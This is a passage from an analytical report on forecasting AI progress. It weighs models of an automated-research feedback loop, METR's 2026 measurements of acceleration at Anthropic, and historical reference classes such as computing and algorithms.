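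Nearly all of that comes from the immediate eightfold speed-up, and the loop mainly keeps the speed-up from fading early. But the evidence for the eightfold figure is weak. In one survey behind it, five researchers gave estimates for AI progress as a whole ranging from 2x to 20x. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

The model also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. If it can't, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. Forethought's best answer is that algorithmic progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Holding that stock constant also makes the model more conservative, because the stock would probably keep growing.

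### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists asked whether today's partial automation could already sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or chips. They measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

strength = return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × points gained per unit of log efficiency

Each round of improvement sets off a larger one if the result is above 1 and a smaller one if it is below 1, in which case progress fades unless outside inputs keep growing. Capability is measured in points on Epoch AI's index.

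Efficiency and research effort have both tripled yearly, so the return to research is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the relation between training computation and index scores that one unit of log efficiency (a 2.7-fold gain) adds 6.5 points to the index score. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's researchers would have to get about 15% more done after switching to Opus 4.8.

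They probably don't. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. That puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, or less if staff overstated the gain, as they probably did.

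With a loop of 0.56, an outside boost of 1 leads to another 0.56, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. In the long run, AI assistance of this strength could more than double the effect of growing research effort without ever becoming self-sustaining. A large speed-up therefore doesn't prove that the loop has passed the threshold.

The verdict is also sensitive to the estimates used. The tripling of efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate of 10x a year for all stages of training. If efficiency grew that fast and effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9%. But effort may have grown faster as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for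 METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

Bottlenecks could also stop a loop that starts out strong. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, because AI is better at problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, than at inventing new designs.

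*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps, and each further 1% improvement took very roughly 16 hours of work. METR then let six AI models work alone from an advanced entry, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

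### What did the laboratories measure in 2026?

Newer evidence suggests more acceleration than most forecasters expected. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal data, staff and scores for unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

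METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, though it could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty. Most of that share came from AI assisting people. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

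These results are hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

The comparison also depends on the starting period, which may have been unusually slow, and on an index of easily checked tasks. According to Globaia, a site that charts METR's findings, adding other companies' models lowers the speed-up from 1.9x to 1.4x. Part of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with its rivals.

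Anthropic's own figures show automation of its research spreading quickly. The company divided that research into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. The share in which Claude did most of the work and a person approved the result rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and no kind of task was fully automated. Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, which exactly matched those of staff in 59% of cases, while two members of staff rating the same task agreed in only 35%.

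Staff surveys are much less reliable. In October, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress had only doubled. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. METR treated the survey answers as very weak evidence, and in May it had similarly criticized an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey.

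The doubling could be a one-time jump or the start of a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of both within days of METR's report. According to Globaia's summary of its forecasts, 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old pace if the new speed holds, and four to five years' worth if there is a feedback loop. The group's model assumes the loop, so the higher figure is reliable only if that assumption is right.

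Computers are a partial precedent for a technology that helps to improve itself. Engineers have used them to design better chips for decades, and the cost of computation fell very fast for much of that time. Progress still slowed after 2005, because better design tools couldn't remove the limit set by heat. A technology can therefore help to improve itself for decades and still slow down. But AI may be able to take over far more of its own research than computers did, so this precedent doesn't rule out a stronger feedback loop.

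### One technology or several?

A language model's price depends on chips, algorithms and profit margins, and its capabilities also depend on the size of the training run. Each of these factors has its own history. The main source of gains has also changed since 2020, from larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Computing is a natural comparison because it also advanced through a chain of methods. Vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, and single transistors to integrated circuits, while the cost of a calculation kept falling. Nordhaus's figures imply that it fell by an average of 1.6x a year from 1945 to 2006. Progress continued for six decades, but only one of those decades averaged more than 2x a year. Putting AI in this class therefore implies a higher estimate of how long progress will last and a lower estimate of its average speed.

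Software may be a better match, since algorithms account for most of the recent fall in AI's costs. The patent study predicted that most of the fastest-improving technologies would be software, but its predictions for software were its least reliable. Forethought's report on automated research cites a survey that measured progress in algorithms in general more directly. For problems with very large amounts of data, close to half of the families of algorithms had hardly improved in several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter had doubled more than once a year.

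By that count, about 25% of algorithm families have improved very rapidly, compared with 1.5% of Farmer and Lafond's products. The algorithm figures are averages over decades, so a family could qualify through one major advance followed by a long period without progress. They also measure computing steps, which are only part of what a user pays for.

The table shows how much the choice of class matters. The last column is calculated from the average length of very rapid runs among the known cases in each class, assuming that a run has a constant chance of ending each year.

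| Reference class | Share that improve very rapidly | Chance that a very rapid run lasts three more years |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond's 66 products | 1.5% | 47% (one run of four years) |
| Nine computing and communications technologies | None (9% by Laplace's rule) | No runs identified |
| Algorithms for very large problems | About 25% | No data |
| Computation, components per chip and mixed-integer solvers | Not a sample: chosen for their speed | 83% (three runs averaging 16 years) |

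For AI, the middle column mainly helps us decide how much to trust conflicting measurements. An estimate of 13x a year is more believable if a quarter of the technologies in the reference class pass 2x than if almost none do.

The last column matters more, but its figures are softer, because they rest on a single run and on three famous ones.

### When should a causal model replace the base rate?

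No rule picks out the correct reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but for AI, a narrow class lacks the cases needed for those statistics. The class of technologies that process information, improve very rapidly and help with their own research fits AI well but has no past members. Broadening it to all technologies adds plenty of members, but most are chemicals and so unlike AI.

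A feature is worth using to define the reference class if it made a clear difference among past cases. Information processing qualifies because technologies that do it were far more likely to keep up with Moore's law. Forecasters should also choose the feature before they see which answer it gives. Someone who picks solar power as the class because it proved sceptics wrong, or DNA sequencing because it slowed down, is assuming the conclusion.

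The two most debated features, fast-growing inputs and automated research, can't be tested this way because most of the historical series don't record research spending, and none comes from a technology that did much of its own research. A forecaster has to reason about these features from causes instead.

Causal reasoning has a mixed record. Moore used it in 1975 to predict correctly that progress in chips would slow, but energy modellers used it to predict, wrongly, that solar costs would level off. Moore calculated his forecast from a limit he could measure.

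The argument about money is the AI argument most similar to Moore's. Spending that quadruples every year would become impossibly large around 2030 on any reasonable assumptions, so a forecast for the 2030s should start from that limit rather than from past rates. The limit barely constrains a forecast for 2027, because large companies and investors could still raise the sums required.

Models of automated research are still too uncertain to replace a base rate. Forethought's estimate of the return to research ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers both a quick fade and a sharp acceleration. The conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues reverses when one published estimate replaces another. These models are still a good reason to widen the forecast in both directions, especially upwards for the pace of new capabilities.

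Better data could change that within a year or two. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much computation their training runs use, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, outsiders could calculate the strength of the loop every few months and see whether it was approaching 1.
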